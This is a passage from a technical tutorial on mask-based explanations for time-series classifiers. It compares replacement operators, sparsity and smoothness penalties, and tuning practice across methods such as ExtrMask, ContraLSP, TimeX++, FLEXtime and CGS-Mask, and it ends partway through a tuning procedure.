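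Every distance except 0 occurs on both sides of the point, so the weights add up to 1 + 2 × 0.7533 = 2.507. The point's own share is 1/2.507, or about 40%. At the first or last step of the series, where neighbours exist on only one side, the share is 57%. A width of 8 lowers the share for points away from the ends to about 5%.

Blurring barely changes partly masked points. With a maximum blur width of 1, a mask of 0.5 still leaves 79% of the original value, and a mask of 0.75 leaves 99.9%, not 75%.

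### ExtrMask's learned replacements

Enguehard objected to local averages for another reason. A series might have regular spikes followed by a larger spike at the end. Any one of the regular spikes is probably unimportant, because it repeats the others. But a local average flattens it, and if the missing spike changes the model's prediction, the mask will mark that spike as important. Enguehard argues that the replacement should be another ordinary spike, which requires information from further away in the series.

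Whether this replacement is better depends on what the user wants to test. Replacing a heartbeat with a normal one tests whether the beat's particular shape matters to the model, but not whether its presence does. A missing heartbeat is itself a medical event, so a user may want to know whether the model would respond to one.

Enguehard's ExtremalMask, often shortened to ExtrMask, trains its replacement network together with the mask. The network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which processes a series step by step and keeps a memory of the steps so far. The main version runs in both directions, so each replacement can depend on earlier and later values.

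The network could in principle rewrite the whole series without a mask. But it could then pack the information the model needs into a few positions and make the rest look unimportant. ExtrMask prevents this by keeping the usual blend, in which each mask entry ties its position to the original value. This leaves another loophole. If the network copies its input, so that $\mathrm{NN}(x)=x$, the mask can be 0 everywhere and the prediction will not change. Both terms of the preservation objective are then at their lowest, yet the mask has explained nothing. Enguehard therefore added the same penalty on the size of the replacements as in the deletion loss:

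$$\min_{m,\,\mathrm{NN}}\;\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert \mathrm{NN}(x)\rVert_1+\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

A replacement then stays near zero unless a different value helps preserve the prediction. Enguehard set both weights to 1 after finding that a smaller $\lambda_2$ did too little to discourage copying.

The penalty discourages copying but does not rule it out. If the model needs a value exactly, keeping it adds a penalty of $\lambda_1$, while setting its mask to 0 and reproducing it with the network adds a penalty of $\lambda_2|x|$. With equal weights, copying gives the smaller penalty whenever $|x|$ is below 1. In standardised data, that means any value within one standard deviation of the mean, or about 68% of values if they follow a normal distribution. If the network is flexible enough to copy such values, the explanation could omit them even though the model needs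 them.

For the same reason, the comparison experiments in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) use a variant of ExtrMask that pulls the replacements towards a neutral reference series. This variant suits data in which zero is not neutral. In either case, it helps to plot the replacements next to the original series, since a close match means that the mask has hidden very little.

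Enguehard also tested how much the network contributes by replacing masked inputs to the MIMIC-III mortality model with zero, with the output of a GRU that reads only forwards, or with the output of a GRU that reads in both directions. For each option, Enguehard removed the 20% of values that the mask ranked highest and measured the cross-entropy between the new and original predictions. A higher cross-entropy means that removing those values changed the prediction more.

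| Replacement used to fit the mask | Score when the test inserts time averages | Score when the test inserts zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.116 ± 0.004 | 0.305 ± 0.015 |
| One-directional GRU | 0.122 ± 0.004 | 0.344 ± 0.017 |
| Two-directional GRU | 0.118 ± 0.008 | 0.318 ± 0.057 |

(The published results for inserted zeros appear to have two column headings swapped; the scores above correct for this.)

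Replacing masked values with zeros worked nearly as well as using either network and clearly better than Dynamask, which scored 0.097 and 0.106. Enguehard's explanation is that many clinical measurements change little over time. Dynamask replaced each value with an average from the same patient, which is often almost the value itself, so the flat-series failure also occurs on real records. In standardised data, zero is the average of all patients, so it removes much more information.

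The scores support that explanation. Inserting time averages left the model's accuracy at about 98% for all three masks, while inserting zeros lowered it to about 95%. But Dynamask also differs from the zero version in its penalties and fitting procedure, so the gap between them doesn't come from the replacements alone. The three rows of the table give a fairer comparison and show a modest gain from learning.

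Enguehard expected the two-directional network to do best because it can use future values, but it scored slightly lower than the one-directional network and varied more between runs. With differences this small, the simpler network is a reasonable choice, and zeros are a useful baseline for any standardised dataset.

### Replacements that leak the label

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* that blurred and learned replacements stay so close to the original values that they still contain evidence for the predicted class. Because of this label leakage, the model can recognise the class from the supposedly hidden values, so the mask can leave out inputs the prediction depends on.

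For example, suppose a series is zero except for one spike of 10, and the model detects any value above 3. A blur of width 1 with a mask of 0 everywhere reduces the spike to 40% of its height, or 4.0, with 2.4 on either side. The model still detects the spike even though the mask has replaced every value, so the spike receives no importance.

The evidence on leakage from learned replacements is mixed. Liu and colleagues illustrate leakage with a learned replacement that follows the original series, but in one of their experiments ExtrMask's replacements are close to 0. Leakage depends on how strongly the penalty constrains the network, but replacements near 0 may look unlike any real series.

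Their method, ContraLSP, trains a two-directional GRU to produce replacements that resemble a different group of series. In each training batch, it sorts the current replacements into two clusters. For each replacement $r_i$, it then selects the nearest members of the same cluster and random members of the other cluster. $D^+$ is the average distance to the former and $D^-$ the average distance to the latter, where distance is the sum of absolute differences. The loss pulls $r_i$ towards the other cluster:

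$$\mathcal{L}_i=\max(0,\;D^--D^++b)+\lVert r_i\rVert_1$$

This is a triplet loss, which compares a replacement with examples from two clusters. A triplet loss normally pulls similar items together, but ContraLSP uses it to pull the replacement toward the other cluster. The margin $b$, set to 1, specifies how much closer the replacement should be to that cluster than to its own.

The published formula has $-b$ instead of $+b$, which contradicts the stated aim. For example, if $D^+$ is 2 and $D^-$ is 2.5, the replacement is still closer to its own cluster. The formula above gives a distance loss of 1.5, so training keeps moving the replacement away from that cluster, but the published formula gives 0, so the distance loss no longer moves it.

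Even with the correct sign, the loss may not separate the classes, because ContraLSP forms the clusters without using the labels. In hospital data, the clusters might separate old patients from young ones instead of survivors from non-survivors. Both clusters also consist of replacements, so the loss doesn't compare replacements directly with real series. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that working without labels may produce contrasts that are too weak. Removing the triplet loss lowered the AUP on the State task only from 0.90 to 0.88.

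A contrasting replacement also changes what the mask means. Suppose a model predicts class 1 when the sum of five values is positive, and all five are 1. If masked values become 0, keeping one value is enough to preserve the prediction. If they become −1, three values must be kept to outweigh the two that are masked. Both masks are valid, but their sizes are not comparable because the second includes the extra evidence needed to overcome replacements that oppose the prediction.

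### Keeping the perturbed series realistic

Drawing replacement values at random is a simple way to avoid relying on a single arbitrary reference value. Ma and colleagues compute the mean and variance of each feature at each time step from the training data, then draw each replacement from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. Fitting the mask should involve averaging over several draws, since one unusual draw could change the prediction.

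Replacements drawn independently are each plausible but often form an implausible series. Suppose heart rates have a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute across patients, and neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.95. The difference between neighbours then has a standard deviation of $15\sqrt{2(1-0.95)}$, or 4.7 beats per minute. Between independent draws it is $15\sqrt{2}$, or 21 beats per minute, so the model receives a series much more jagged than a patient would produce.

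In *TIMEX++*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to fix this with another network. Their method first fills the masked positions with random draws. The network then takes the original series and the mask and outputs a complete new series. It is trained to keep the prediction unchanged, match the distribution of the original data closely, and stay close to the randomly filled series.

The comparison used four artificial datasets, and the table shows results for two of them, FreqShapes and SeqComb-UV. Log-likelihood estimates how probable the perturbed series would be among real ones, so higher is better. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two collections of samples, so lower is better.

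| Replacement | FreqShapes, log-likelihood | FreqShapes, MMD | SeqComb-UV, log-likelihood | SeqComb-UV, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −36.7 | 0.077 | −90.1 | 0.167 |
| Dataset mean | −36.5 | 0.078 | −83.0 | 0.111 |
| Random draws | −53.9 | 0.024 | −100.0 | 0.009 |
| Generated series | −28.8 | 0.016 | −57.9 | 0.078 |

On these two datasets, the generated series did best on three of the four measures. Random draws had the worst likelihood on both datasets but the best MMD on SeqComb-UV, probably because they reproduce the usual range of values while destroying the order within each series. Whether a replacement counts as in-distribution therefore depends partly on the measure.

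The generating network rewrites the entire series, so a mask of 1 no longer guarantees that a value stays unchanged, which breaks one of Crabbé and van der Schaar's two conditions. The network also receives the values it is supposed to hide, so it can leak the label just as ExtrMask's network can. The main safeguard is the penalty for moving away from the randomly filled series. Removing this penalty lowered the method's AUPRC on electrocardiograms from 0.660 to 0.152. Removing the term that keeps the data realistic lowered it only to 0.642, so realism contributed much less to finding the right values on this dataset.

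*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2026) extends TimeX++ to counterfactuals, which are altered series that the model assigns to a different class. An unrestricted search often finds meaningless noise that fools the model. The extended method penalizes changes outside the part that the mask selects. Its realism term is also a penalty, so it can only discourage off-distribution inputs, though the paper describes it as eliminating them. The optimization can accept some penalty if doing so improves the other terms in the objective.

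Ma and colleagues go further and argue that any direct replacement of input values can break the links between them. Lowering a patient's blood pressure at one hour while leaving the next hour unchanged can produce readings that no real patient would have. Their method, TimePNS, learns a small set of hidden factors that could have generated the series, and how those factors affect each other. It changes one factor at one point in time, estimates the effect on later factors, and turns the result back into a series. The drop in the model's confidence measures how necessary that factor was.

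This keeps the perturbation consistent over time if the learned factors are right. Any errors in the factors carry over into the explanation, and nobody can check the factors directly on hospital data. TimePNS still uses independent random draws to define the sufficiency and necessity of its masks, so it avoids the problem in only one part of the method.

### Masks over frequencies

In some signals, no single moment stands out as important. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies cosine waves by frequency. A map of importance over time is hard to read because every part of the wave helps determine its frequency. A map over frequencies highlights a single component at 1 Hz for one of the classes. These maps come from gradients, but a mask over time steps is hard to read for the same reason.

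A frequency mask first converts the series into frequency components, removes some of them, and converts the result back:

$$x'=g^{-1}\big(m\odot g(x)\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $g$ is usually the discrete Fourier transform, which represents a series as a sum of waves. The model being explained still receives an ordinary series and needs no retraining.

*FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) applies thousands of random on-off masks in this way. It scores each frequency by the model's average output for the class over the masks that keep that frequency. It does not optimise a mask, so it needs no gradients and works with an online service that returns only predictions.

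In an artificial test, each series was a sum of 10 to 50 waves, and the model had to identify which of four frequencies were present. For a model trained on noisy series, FreqRISE ranked the correct frequencies highest every time. Two gradient-based methods found 52% and 64% of them.

Brüsch and colleagues also tested recordings of spoken digits, removing the most important parts first and measuring how quickly the model lost confidence, with lower scores being better. For recognising the digit, random masks scored 0.207 over time, 0.119 over frequency (FreqRISE), and 0.076 over both together. This makes sense, because a spoken word depends on which frequencies occur and in what order. For recognising the speaker's gender, frequency alone did best, at 0.226. The method matters as well as the domain. Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, scored 0.121 for digits using time alone, almost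 the same as FreqRISE.

Removing individual Fourier components can damage a signal. A one-second recording has components only at whole numbers of hertz, so a tone at 2.5 Hz is spread over several of them. No single mask entry can remove it, and removing a few components leaves artifacts. FLEXtime, which Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXtime*, introduced, therefore uses a bank of filters that each pass one band of frequencies. Gradient descent learns how much of each band to keep:

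$$x'=\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l\,(h_l * x)$$

The term $h_l * x$ is the series after filter $l$, and masked bands become zero. For comparison, the paper adapts Dynamask to individual frequencies and calls the result FreqMask. The first results column below gives the AUPRC on artificial data with known answers. The other columns give the probability of the true class when only the top 10% of frequencies remain.

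| Method | Artificial data | Spoken digits | Sleep stages | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEXtime | 0.90 | 0.907 | 0.746 | 0.868 |
| FreqRISE | 0.94 | 0.858 | 0.638 | 0.862 |
| FreqMask | 0.10 | 0.557 | 0.619 | 0.888 |
| Random choice | – | 0.207 | 0.289 | 0.811 |

FLEXtime has a clear advantage on speech and sleep recordings. On heartbeats, a random choice does almost as well as any of the methods, so the test is weak evidence of their quality. Brüsch and colleagues chose FLEXtime's settings using the same score on validation data, which may favour it.

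FreqMask's poor result on the artificial data may be another case of the flat-series failure. FreqMask replaces the strength of each frequency with the average over its neighbours. The test data contain whole bands of activity, so the neighbours of an important frequency are often just as strong, and the replacement then changes little.

In the sleep recordings, FLEXtime's frequency mask highlighted a peak near 13 Hz for one stage of light sleep. Sleep researchers recognise that stage partly by sleep spindles, short bursts of brain activity at 12 to 14 Hz. A mask over time could have shown when a burst occurred, but not that its frequency mattered.

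### Readings carried forward in clinical data

Hospital staff may measure a patient's heart rate every hour but take blood only once or twice a day. Models such as Enguehard's fill the gaps by carrying the last reading forward. *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations* (2026) describes a version of this method for MIMIC-III that uses the dataset mean if a patient has no reading. If there is only one reading, it fills the whole row, so every value in the row is the same.

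Suppose a patient's blood tests give a lactate level of 2, then 4 at hour 10, then 3 at hour 16. The model receives the value 4 six times, once for each hour from 10 to 15, although staff measured it only once. Masking hour 10 leaves five copies, so the prediction may not change even if it depends on that test.

A moving average with $W=1$ makes matters worse:

| Hour | 9 | 10 | 11 to 14 | 15 | 16 |
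|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's input | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Replacement | 2.67 | 3.33 | 4 | 3.67 | 3.33 |

The replacement changes nothing at hours 11 to 14, so the error has no gradient there. Any importance the fit assigns will fall on the edges of the plateau, and hour 15 may look important although nothing happened to the patient then. The hidden reading also still affects the replacements at hours 9 and 16.

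Replacing the copies with zero does change them, but the mask may still keep only one, perhaps the one at hour 13. As with the two thermometers earlier, any copy might do, so a doctor could waste time looking for an event at hour 13.

A better approach is to give each actual measurement a single mask entry that all its copies share. When the mask removes the second test, the operator carries the earlier reading of 2 forward to hour 15, so the data look as they would if hospital staff had not done that test. The analyst must save the original measurement times before filling the gaps to make this possible. Without them, a run of identical values is a reasonable but imperfect guide to which values are copies, since two tests can give the same result.

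### Matching the operator to the data

An analyst can check how much a mask depends on the operator by fitting masks to the same series with two operators that rest on different assumptions, such as replacement with zeros and with a moving average. A value that appears important only with zeros probably matters for its level, while one that appears important with both operators is more likely to matter for a local change as well.

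| Data | Suitable replacement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised features whose level matters, such as laboratory results or age | Zero, which is the dataset mean | Combinations of values that no real case has |
| Sensors that hover around a fixed level | The series' own time average | Cannot show that the level matters |
| Short events in a smooth series | Moving average or blur, much wider than the event | Misses flat stretches and steady trends; a narrow window leaves part of the event |
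| Predictions made before later values are known | Past-only average or one-directional network | A short window leaves much of the original value |
| Smooth signals with whole segments masked | Linear interpolation | Cannot show that a steady trend matters |
| Repeating patterns | Learned replacement with a penalty | The network may copy what it should hide |
| Groups of series with contrasting patterns | ContraLSP's contrastive replacement | The groups may not match the classes |
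| Values that vary almost independently | Several random draws | Jagged series if neighbouring values are correlated |
| Models that react badly to unfamiliar inputs | Generated series, as in TimeX++ | Kept values may change, and hidden ones may leak |
| Speech, brain waves and vibrations | Zero for masked frequency bands, as in FLEXtime | Does not show when something happened |
| Clinical readings carried forward | The previous reading, applied to all copies together | Requires the original measurement times |

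## Choosing the sparsity and smoothness penalties

A mask that keeps every value reproduces the prediction perfectly but doesn't show which values matter. To prevent this, a sparsity penalty increases with how much the mask keeps. A smoothness penalty increases with the size of the jumps in the mask between neighbouring time steps. The user sets the weight of each penalty, and for the same model and patient, one setting can give a mask of ten values and another a mask of several hundred.

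### Four sparsity penalties

The simplest penalty is L1, the sum of the mask values multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. It penalizes every entry at the same rate, so an entry stays above zero only if lowering it further would add more to the prediction error than it takes off the penalty. In the five-value example from earlier, the model used only the third value and the error was $11.1\,(1-m)^2$. Adding $\lambda m$ moves the best value of $m$ from 1 to $1-\lambda/22.2$. A weight of 1 gives about 0.95, a weight of 10 gives 0.55, and any weight above 22.2 gives 0, even though the prediction depends entirely on that value. The right weight also depends on the units of the model's outputs. If the outputs were ten times larger, the squared error would be a hundred times larger, and $\lambda$ would have to grow by the same factor.

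Crabbé and van der Schaar avoided L1 because masks fitted with different weights are hard to compare, a problem that Fong and colleagues had already noted for images. Their area penalty sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and measures the squared distance to a vector $r_a$ of zeros followed by ones:

$$L_a=\lVert \mathrm{sort}(m)-r_a\rVert^2$$

The user sets the area $a$, the fraction of ones in $r_a$. Sorting the values lets the error determine which of them become ones.

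Another option is to count the values that the mask keeps at all, however strongly. This count is called L0. It changes in whole steps, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so ContraLSP adds random noise to make it smooth. Each mask entry is a gate with a learned centre $\mu'$. During fitting, the program adds noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\delta$ and clips the result:

$$m=\min\big(1,\max(0,\mu'+\varepsilon)\big),\qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert m\rVert_0=\sum\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu'}{\delta}\right)$$

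The penalty is the expected number of open gates (those above 0), where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. With $\delta=0.5$, which Liu and colleagues used on the State task, a gate centred on 1 is open with probability 0.98 and a gate centred on −1 with probability 0.02. The gates have no noise after fitting.

TimePNS, the method of Ma and colleagues, learns a probability $\pi$ for each value and draws a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities. Its penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from a prior that keeps each value independently with a small probability $r$:

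$$\sum\left[\pi\log\frac{\pi}{r}+(1-\pi)\log\frac{1-\pi}{1-r}\right]$$

These four penalties disagree about what a good mask looks like. Take a sharp mask (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and a uniformly grey one (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). For the gates, suppose the sharp mask has one centre at 1 and four at −1, and the grey mask has all five at 0.2. For the divergence, read the mask values as probabilities. Before multiplying by any weight, the penalties are:

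| Penalty | What the user sets | Sharp mask | Grey mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weight | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Area, with $a=0.2$ | Area and weight | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Expected L0, with $\delta=0.5$ | Weight and noise | 1.07 | 3.28 |
| Divergence, with $r=0.2$ | Prior rate and weight | 2.50 | 0.00 |

L1 gives the two masks the same penalty. If the model sums five values of 1 and the replacement is 0, both masks also give the same output, so nothing in the objective favours the readable one. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) describes the same problem in images, where dimming the whole picture evenly can satisfy the L1 penalty. It instead compares the distribution of mask values with a target concentrated near 0 and 1.

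The area penalty is 0 for the sharp mask because its sorted values match the target exactly. The grey mask has four values that are 0.2 too high and one that is 0.8 too low, so its penalty is $4\times0.2^2+0.8^2=0.80$. The penalty pulls every entry towards either 0 or 1 and has no minimum in between. It stops pulling once the mask reaches its target, so unlike L1 it doesn't shrink values that the model needs, provided the target area is large enough to include them.

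Expected L0 favours sharp masks for a different reason. It pushes hardest on gates centred on 0 and about seven times less on gates centred on 1 or −1, so it has little effect on a gate that is clearly open. Noise also favours sharp masks, because a gate centred on 0.5 is fully closed in 16% of draws and fully open in another 16%, which makes the prediction unstable if the model depends on that value. Moving the centre above 1 makes the prediction steadier.

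The divergence is lower for the grey mask. If a value doesn't affect the model's output, its probability doesn't affect the error, so the penalty pulls that probability to $r$. The background of a finished mask is therefore 0.2 when $r=0.2$ and 0.5 when $r=0.5$, instead of 0. The error makes the important values stand out. A mask drawn from the all-grey probabilities would omit the third value of the earlier example 80% of the time, for an average error of 8.9.

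The prior rate $r$ also differs from an area because the mask may keep more or less than a fraction $r$ if the error is large enough. Keeping a value with certainty adds $\log((1-r)/r)$ more to the penalty than dropping it with certainty. This difference is 2.20 for $r=0.1$, 1.39 for $r=0.2$ and zero for $r=0.5$, so at $r=0.5$ the penalty no longer favours small masks. Zheng and colleagues varied $r$ when searching for counterfactuals. Higher rates produced more series that changed the predicted class, but they altered more of the input and moved further from the original, so no value of $r$ was best on all three measures.

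### What counts as a value

A mask's area is the fraction of cells it keeps, and on hospital records it matters whether that fraction is of all cells or only of those with measurements. Suppose only 300 of a record's 1,488 cells hold measurements. An area of 0.2 of all cells then allows the mask to keep 298 cells, enough to include almost every measurement, so the mask may be much less selective than 0.2 suggests.

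*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports that, on sparse clinical data, methods that score the full grid, including Dynamask, used part of their allowance on unobserved cells, where a replacement has no effect on the model. The paper therefore removed those cells from every method's final map for the comparison. For a mask, it is better to exclude them before fitting, so that the area counts only measurements. If the model receives readings carried forward, the area should count each measurement and its copies as one.

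### Penalizing jumps over time

Dynamask's smoothness penalty adds up the changes in the mask from one time step to the next, separately for each feature:

$$L_c=\sum_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lvert m_{t+1,i}-m_{t,i}\rvert$$

A block of ones surrounded by zeros has one rise and one fall, so it adds 2 to the smoothness penalty whether it lasts one step or fifty. Ten separate readings add 20, compared with 2 for ten consecutive readings. The penalty suits sustained events, such as a seizure or several hours of low blood pressure, and removes isolated specks that would make a map hard to read.

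The smoothness penalty works against single decisive readings, because with a smoothness weight of $\lambda_c$, an isolated reading adds $2\lambda_c$ on top of the sparsity penalty. If the neighbouring entries stay at 0, the third value of the earlier example settles at $1-2\lambda_c/22.2$, which is 0.91 for a weight of 1 and 0.55 for a weight of 5. The mask can instead spread to the neighbours, which reduces the jump but makes the event look longer than it was.

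The smoothness penalty fits the data badly in the State task. Under the task's published transition probabilities, state 0 lasts a single step nine times out of ten. A correct mask must then drop feature 3 and keep feature 2 for one step before switching back. This adds four jumps to the penalty, while ignoring the change of state adds none.

Smoothing also affects where the extra 1s in the mask end up when the area is larger than the model needs. Without smoothing they scatter, and with smoothing they tend to fall next to regions that already have high values. The map then looks more convincing, but the length of a region partly reflects the area setting. Crabbé and van der Schaar present the smoothness penalty as an optional way to express a prior belief or a user's preference, and a weight of 0 is a sensible starting point.

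Weights can't be copied from one program to another without checking the formula. Ma and colleagues apply Dynamask's penalty to their mask probabilities but divide it by the number of neighbouring pairs. A 48 × 31 record has 1,457 such pairs, so a weight of 1 in their formula equals a weight of about 0.0007 in Dynamask's.

### ContraLSP's trend function

ContraLSP has no penalty on jumps. Instead, it computes the centre of each gate from a free parameter $\mu$ and a temperature $\tau$:

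$$\mu'=\frac{\mu}{1+e^{-\tau\mu}}$$

If $\tau\mu$ is large and positive, $\mu'$ is close to $\mu$. If $\tau\mu$ is large and negative, $\mu'$ is close to 0, and if $\tau$ is 0, $\mu'$ is half of $\mu$. For each feature, a small network called the trend function reads the feature's whole series and outputs one temperature $\tau$ per time step. The formula doesn't require neighbouring entries to be similar, although Liu and colleagues describe this as a smoothness constraint.

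They tested the trend function and the triplet loss by removing each separately. The triplet loss steers the replacements towards a contrasting group of series. The entropy column shows how far the mask values on the truly important inputs are from 0 and 1, and lower entropy means a sharper mask.

| Version, State task | AUP | AUR | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ContraLSP | 0.90 | 0.81 | 500 |
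| Without triplet loss | 0.88 | 0.80 | 760 |
| Without trend function | 0.77 | 0.80 | 150 |
| Without either | 0.76 | 0.74 | 140 |

The trend function matters more than the triplet loss here. The gap is smaller on the switch-feature task, where AUP falls from 0.98 to 0.92 without the trend function and to 0.97 without the triplet loss.

It is less clear that smoothness is the reason. Removing the trend function also changes how strongly a given sparsity weight acts on the gates, and Liu and colleagues don't mention retuning the weight. Halving the weight from 2 to 1 in the full method also lowers AUP to 0.77, but it raises AUR to 0.87, so retuning probably wouldn't close the whole gap. The trend function may also help because it shares its weights across all the series, unlike the free parameters. On the State task, feature 3 determines the label at about 90% of steps in every series, and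 a shared network can learn to favour it.

### Building the mask from strips

*CGS-Mask* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gets connected regions more directly, by building each mask only from strips, which are runs of consecutive time steps within one feature. The user sets the number of strips and the range of their lengths. These settings limit how much the mask can select, so the method needs no sparsity or smoothness weight.

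CGS-Mask pursues the deletion objective, looking for the strips whose replacement changes the prediction most. Strips can't move by small gradient steps, so it uses a genetic algorithm:

1. Create 100 random strip masks and arrange them on a 10 × 10 grid.
2. Replace the values under each mask's strips, run the model, and record how far the prediction moves.
3. Change the masks at random. In the tests on artificial data, a mask exchanges strips with a neighbour on the grid that scores at least as well (probability 0.75), swaps one strip for a new one (0.1), or shifts a strip in time (0.1).
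4. Repeat for 500 generations and return the best mask.

This takes about 50,000 model runs per explanation, but it needs only predictions, not gradients. Lu and colleagues report 20 to 24 seconds per mask on their artificial data and about 5 seconds on MIMIC-III, where they used 100 generations.

They compared the method with Dynamask on artificial series of 50 features and 50 time steps. They also ran a version with strips of length 1, which is equivalent to an ordinary mask of single points.

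| Important values | Dynamask, AUR | Strips of length 1, AUR | Full strips, AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few features | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Few time steps | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Mixture of both | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 250 random points | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the advantage over Dynamask remains without the strips. AUR is the average mask value over the important inputs, so a method that outputs only zeros and ones scores higher than a method that gives the same inputs 0.6. The strips add 0.04 to 0.06. They also lower AUP on the random points from 0.98 to 0.96, as expected when single points matter.

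Even this modest gain depends on choosing suitable strip lengths. Lu and colleagues used 14 strips of 6 to 10 steps when the important features lasted 25 steps, 25 strips of 3 to 5 steps when only five time steps mattered, and 55 strips of 1 to 6 steps for the random points. A user with real data doesn't know which case applies. For MIMIC-III they chose 35 strips of 2 to 6 hours, covering 149 values, or 10% of the input. Because the shortest strip is 2 hours, the mask can't select a single decisive laboratory result without including at least one neighbouring hour.

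Strip masks are easier to read. In a survey of 254 people, 66% ranked the strip mask first among six maps. Participants also had to find the feature with the largest total importance. They took 6 seconds with a binary mask and 85% of answers were correct, compared with 19 seconds and 41% with numerical masks. The task was to add up the scores in each row, so it measured legibility, not whether the masks described the model correctly.

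### How much the weight matters

Enguehard replaced the area penalty with L1 because a suitable area is hard to guess, and trying several areas requires fitting a separate mask for each. But Enguehard's tests of ExtrMask show that L1 needs tuning too. Each row below uses a different sparsity weight, and the columns differ in the weight of the penalty on the learned replacements. State entries are AUP/AUR. The MIMIC-III column gives the cross-entropy after zeros replace the 20% of values that the mask ranks highest, so higher is better.

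| Sparsity weight | State, replacement weight 0.1 | State, replacement weight 1 | State, replacement weight 10 | MIMIC-III, replacement weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51/0.91 | 0.51/0.89 | 0.48/0.90 | 0.534 |
| 0.1 | 0.65/0.83 | 0.63/0.83 | 0.65/0.83 | 0.491 |
| 1 | 0.95/0.08 | 0.89/0.75 | 0.89/0.74 | 0.284 |
| 10 | 0.32/0.16 | 0.30/0.16 | 0.99/0.26 | 0.191 |
| 100 | 0.37/0.20 | 0.35/0.18 | 0.41/0.19 | 0.261 |

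With the replacement weight at 1 and the sparsity weight at 0.01, the mask keeps most of the important values but also many irrelevant ones. At a sparsity weight of 10, the mask collapses. Enguehard attributes this to the penalty forcing nearly all entries to 0, which accounts for the AUR of 0.16. The AUP of 0.30 is lower than the one third obtained by keeping everything, probably because such a mask selects nothing at many thresholds.

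The other State columns suggest a second cause, the copying loophole in learned replacements. At a sparsity weight of 10, raising the replacement weight from 1 to 10 lifts AUP from 0.30 to 0.99. When the sparsity weight is ten times the replacement weight, copying a value incurs a smaller penalty than keeping it if its magnitude is below 10, which covers practically all of the State data. The ratio is the same at a sparsity weight of 1 and a replacement weight of 0.1, where AUR drops to 0.08. The two weights therefore need tuning together. But the mask also collapses when both weights are 100, so the sparsity penalty can be too heavy even when the weights are equal.

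ContraLSP penalizes the count of open gates, but its scores still depend on the sparsity weight. On the State task, with the contrastive weight at 1, sparsity weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 gave AUP/AUR scores of 0.52/0.96, 0.66/0.91, 0.77/0.87, 0.90/0.82 and 0.88/0.23. The last AUR varied widely with the random seed, with a standard deviation of 0.29 over five runs. Doubling the contrastive weight raised the scores at a sparsity weight of 5 to 0.97/0.70.

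Enguehard and Liu et al. could tell which settings worked because they knew which input values determined the labels. Nobody can compute AUP or AUR for a hospital record, where those values are unknown. Choosing the settings with the lowest prediction error wouldn't work either, because it would favour the smallest penalty weight.

A sparsity weight tuned on an artificial task doesn't work on real data either. On MIMIC-III, Enguehard's best sparsity weight was 0.01, and the weight of 1 that suited the artificial State task reached about half the score. Liu and colleagues chose 2.0 for the State task and 0.005 for MIMIC-III, a 400-fold difference, and call the choice of sparsity parameters an inherent limitation of their method.

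They chose the MIMIC-III penalties by replacing the top-ranked values and measuring the change in the prediction. This doesn't require a known answer, but it tunes the mask to a particular test. If the test replaces 20% of the values and a strict penalty has left only 5% above zero, the other 15% are nearly tied and their order means little. A light penalty avoids such ties, which may be why it scores best, even if the model depends on only a few values. The same score is also a poor basis for comparing the mask with methods not tuned on it.

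### Mask information and mask entropy

Two of the scores that Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced describe the mask values themselves. For a set $A$ of inputs, the mask information $I$ and the mask entropy $S$ are

$$I(A)=-\sum_{A}\ln(1-m),\qquad S(A)=-\sum_{A}\big[m\ln m+(1-m)\ln(1-m)\big]$$

Information rises as the mask values approach 1. Entropy is highest when they are all 0.5 and zero when they are all exactly 0 or 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate the difference with two sets of ten values:

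| Mask values | Information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Three of 0.9, seven of 0 | 6.9 | 0.98 |
| Ten of 0.5 | 6.9 | 6.93 |

Both sets have the same information, but only the first picks out particular inputs. Information also has a practical problem: it becomes infinite when a mask value reaches 1, so programs have to cap mask values slightly below 1. A value capped at 0.999 contributes 6.9 and one capped at 0.999999 contributes 13.8, so a different cap can double the score of the same mask.

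Low entropy shows that a mask is sharp, but a sharp mask can be wrong. In the five-value example, the mask (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) has zero entropy but leaves out the only value the model uses. A mask of all ones also has zero entropy, as does every mask CGS-Mask produces. In ContraLSP's ablation, removing the trend function lowered entropy from 500 to 150 but also lowered AUP from 0.90 to 0.77. The area penalty drives most entries to 0 or 1 even if the user has chosen the wrong area. Entropy is therefore useful for spotting a fit that hasn't settled, but not for choosing between penalties.

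### A tuning procedure for real data

When there is no known answer, the change in error with area is the most informative thing to examine. The following procedure assumes the user has already chosen a perturbation operator.

1. Turn smoothing off and fit masks for a range of areas, for example 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5. Small areas deserve closer spacing, because the error usually changes fastest there.
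2. Round each mask to zeros and ones and compute the error again. A grey mask can preserve a prediction that its rounded version loses, and users generally read the map as if it were rounded.
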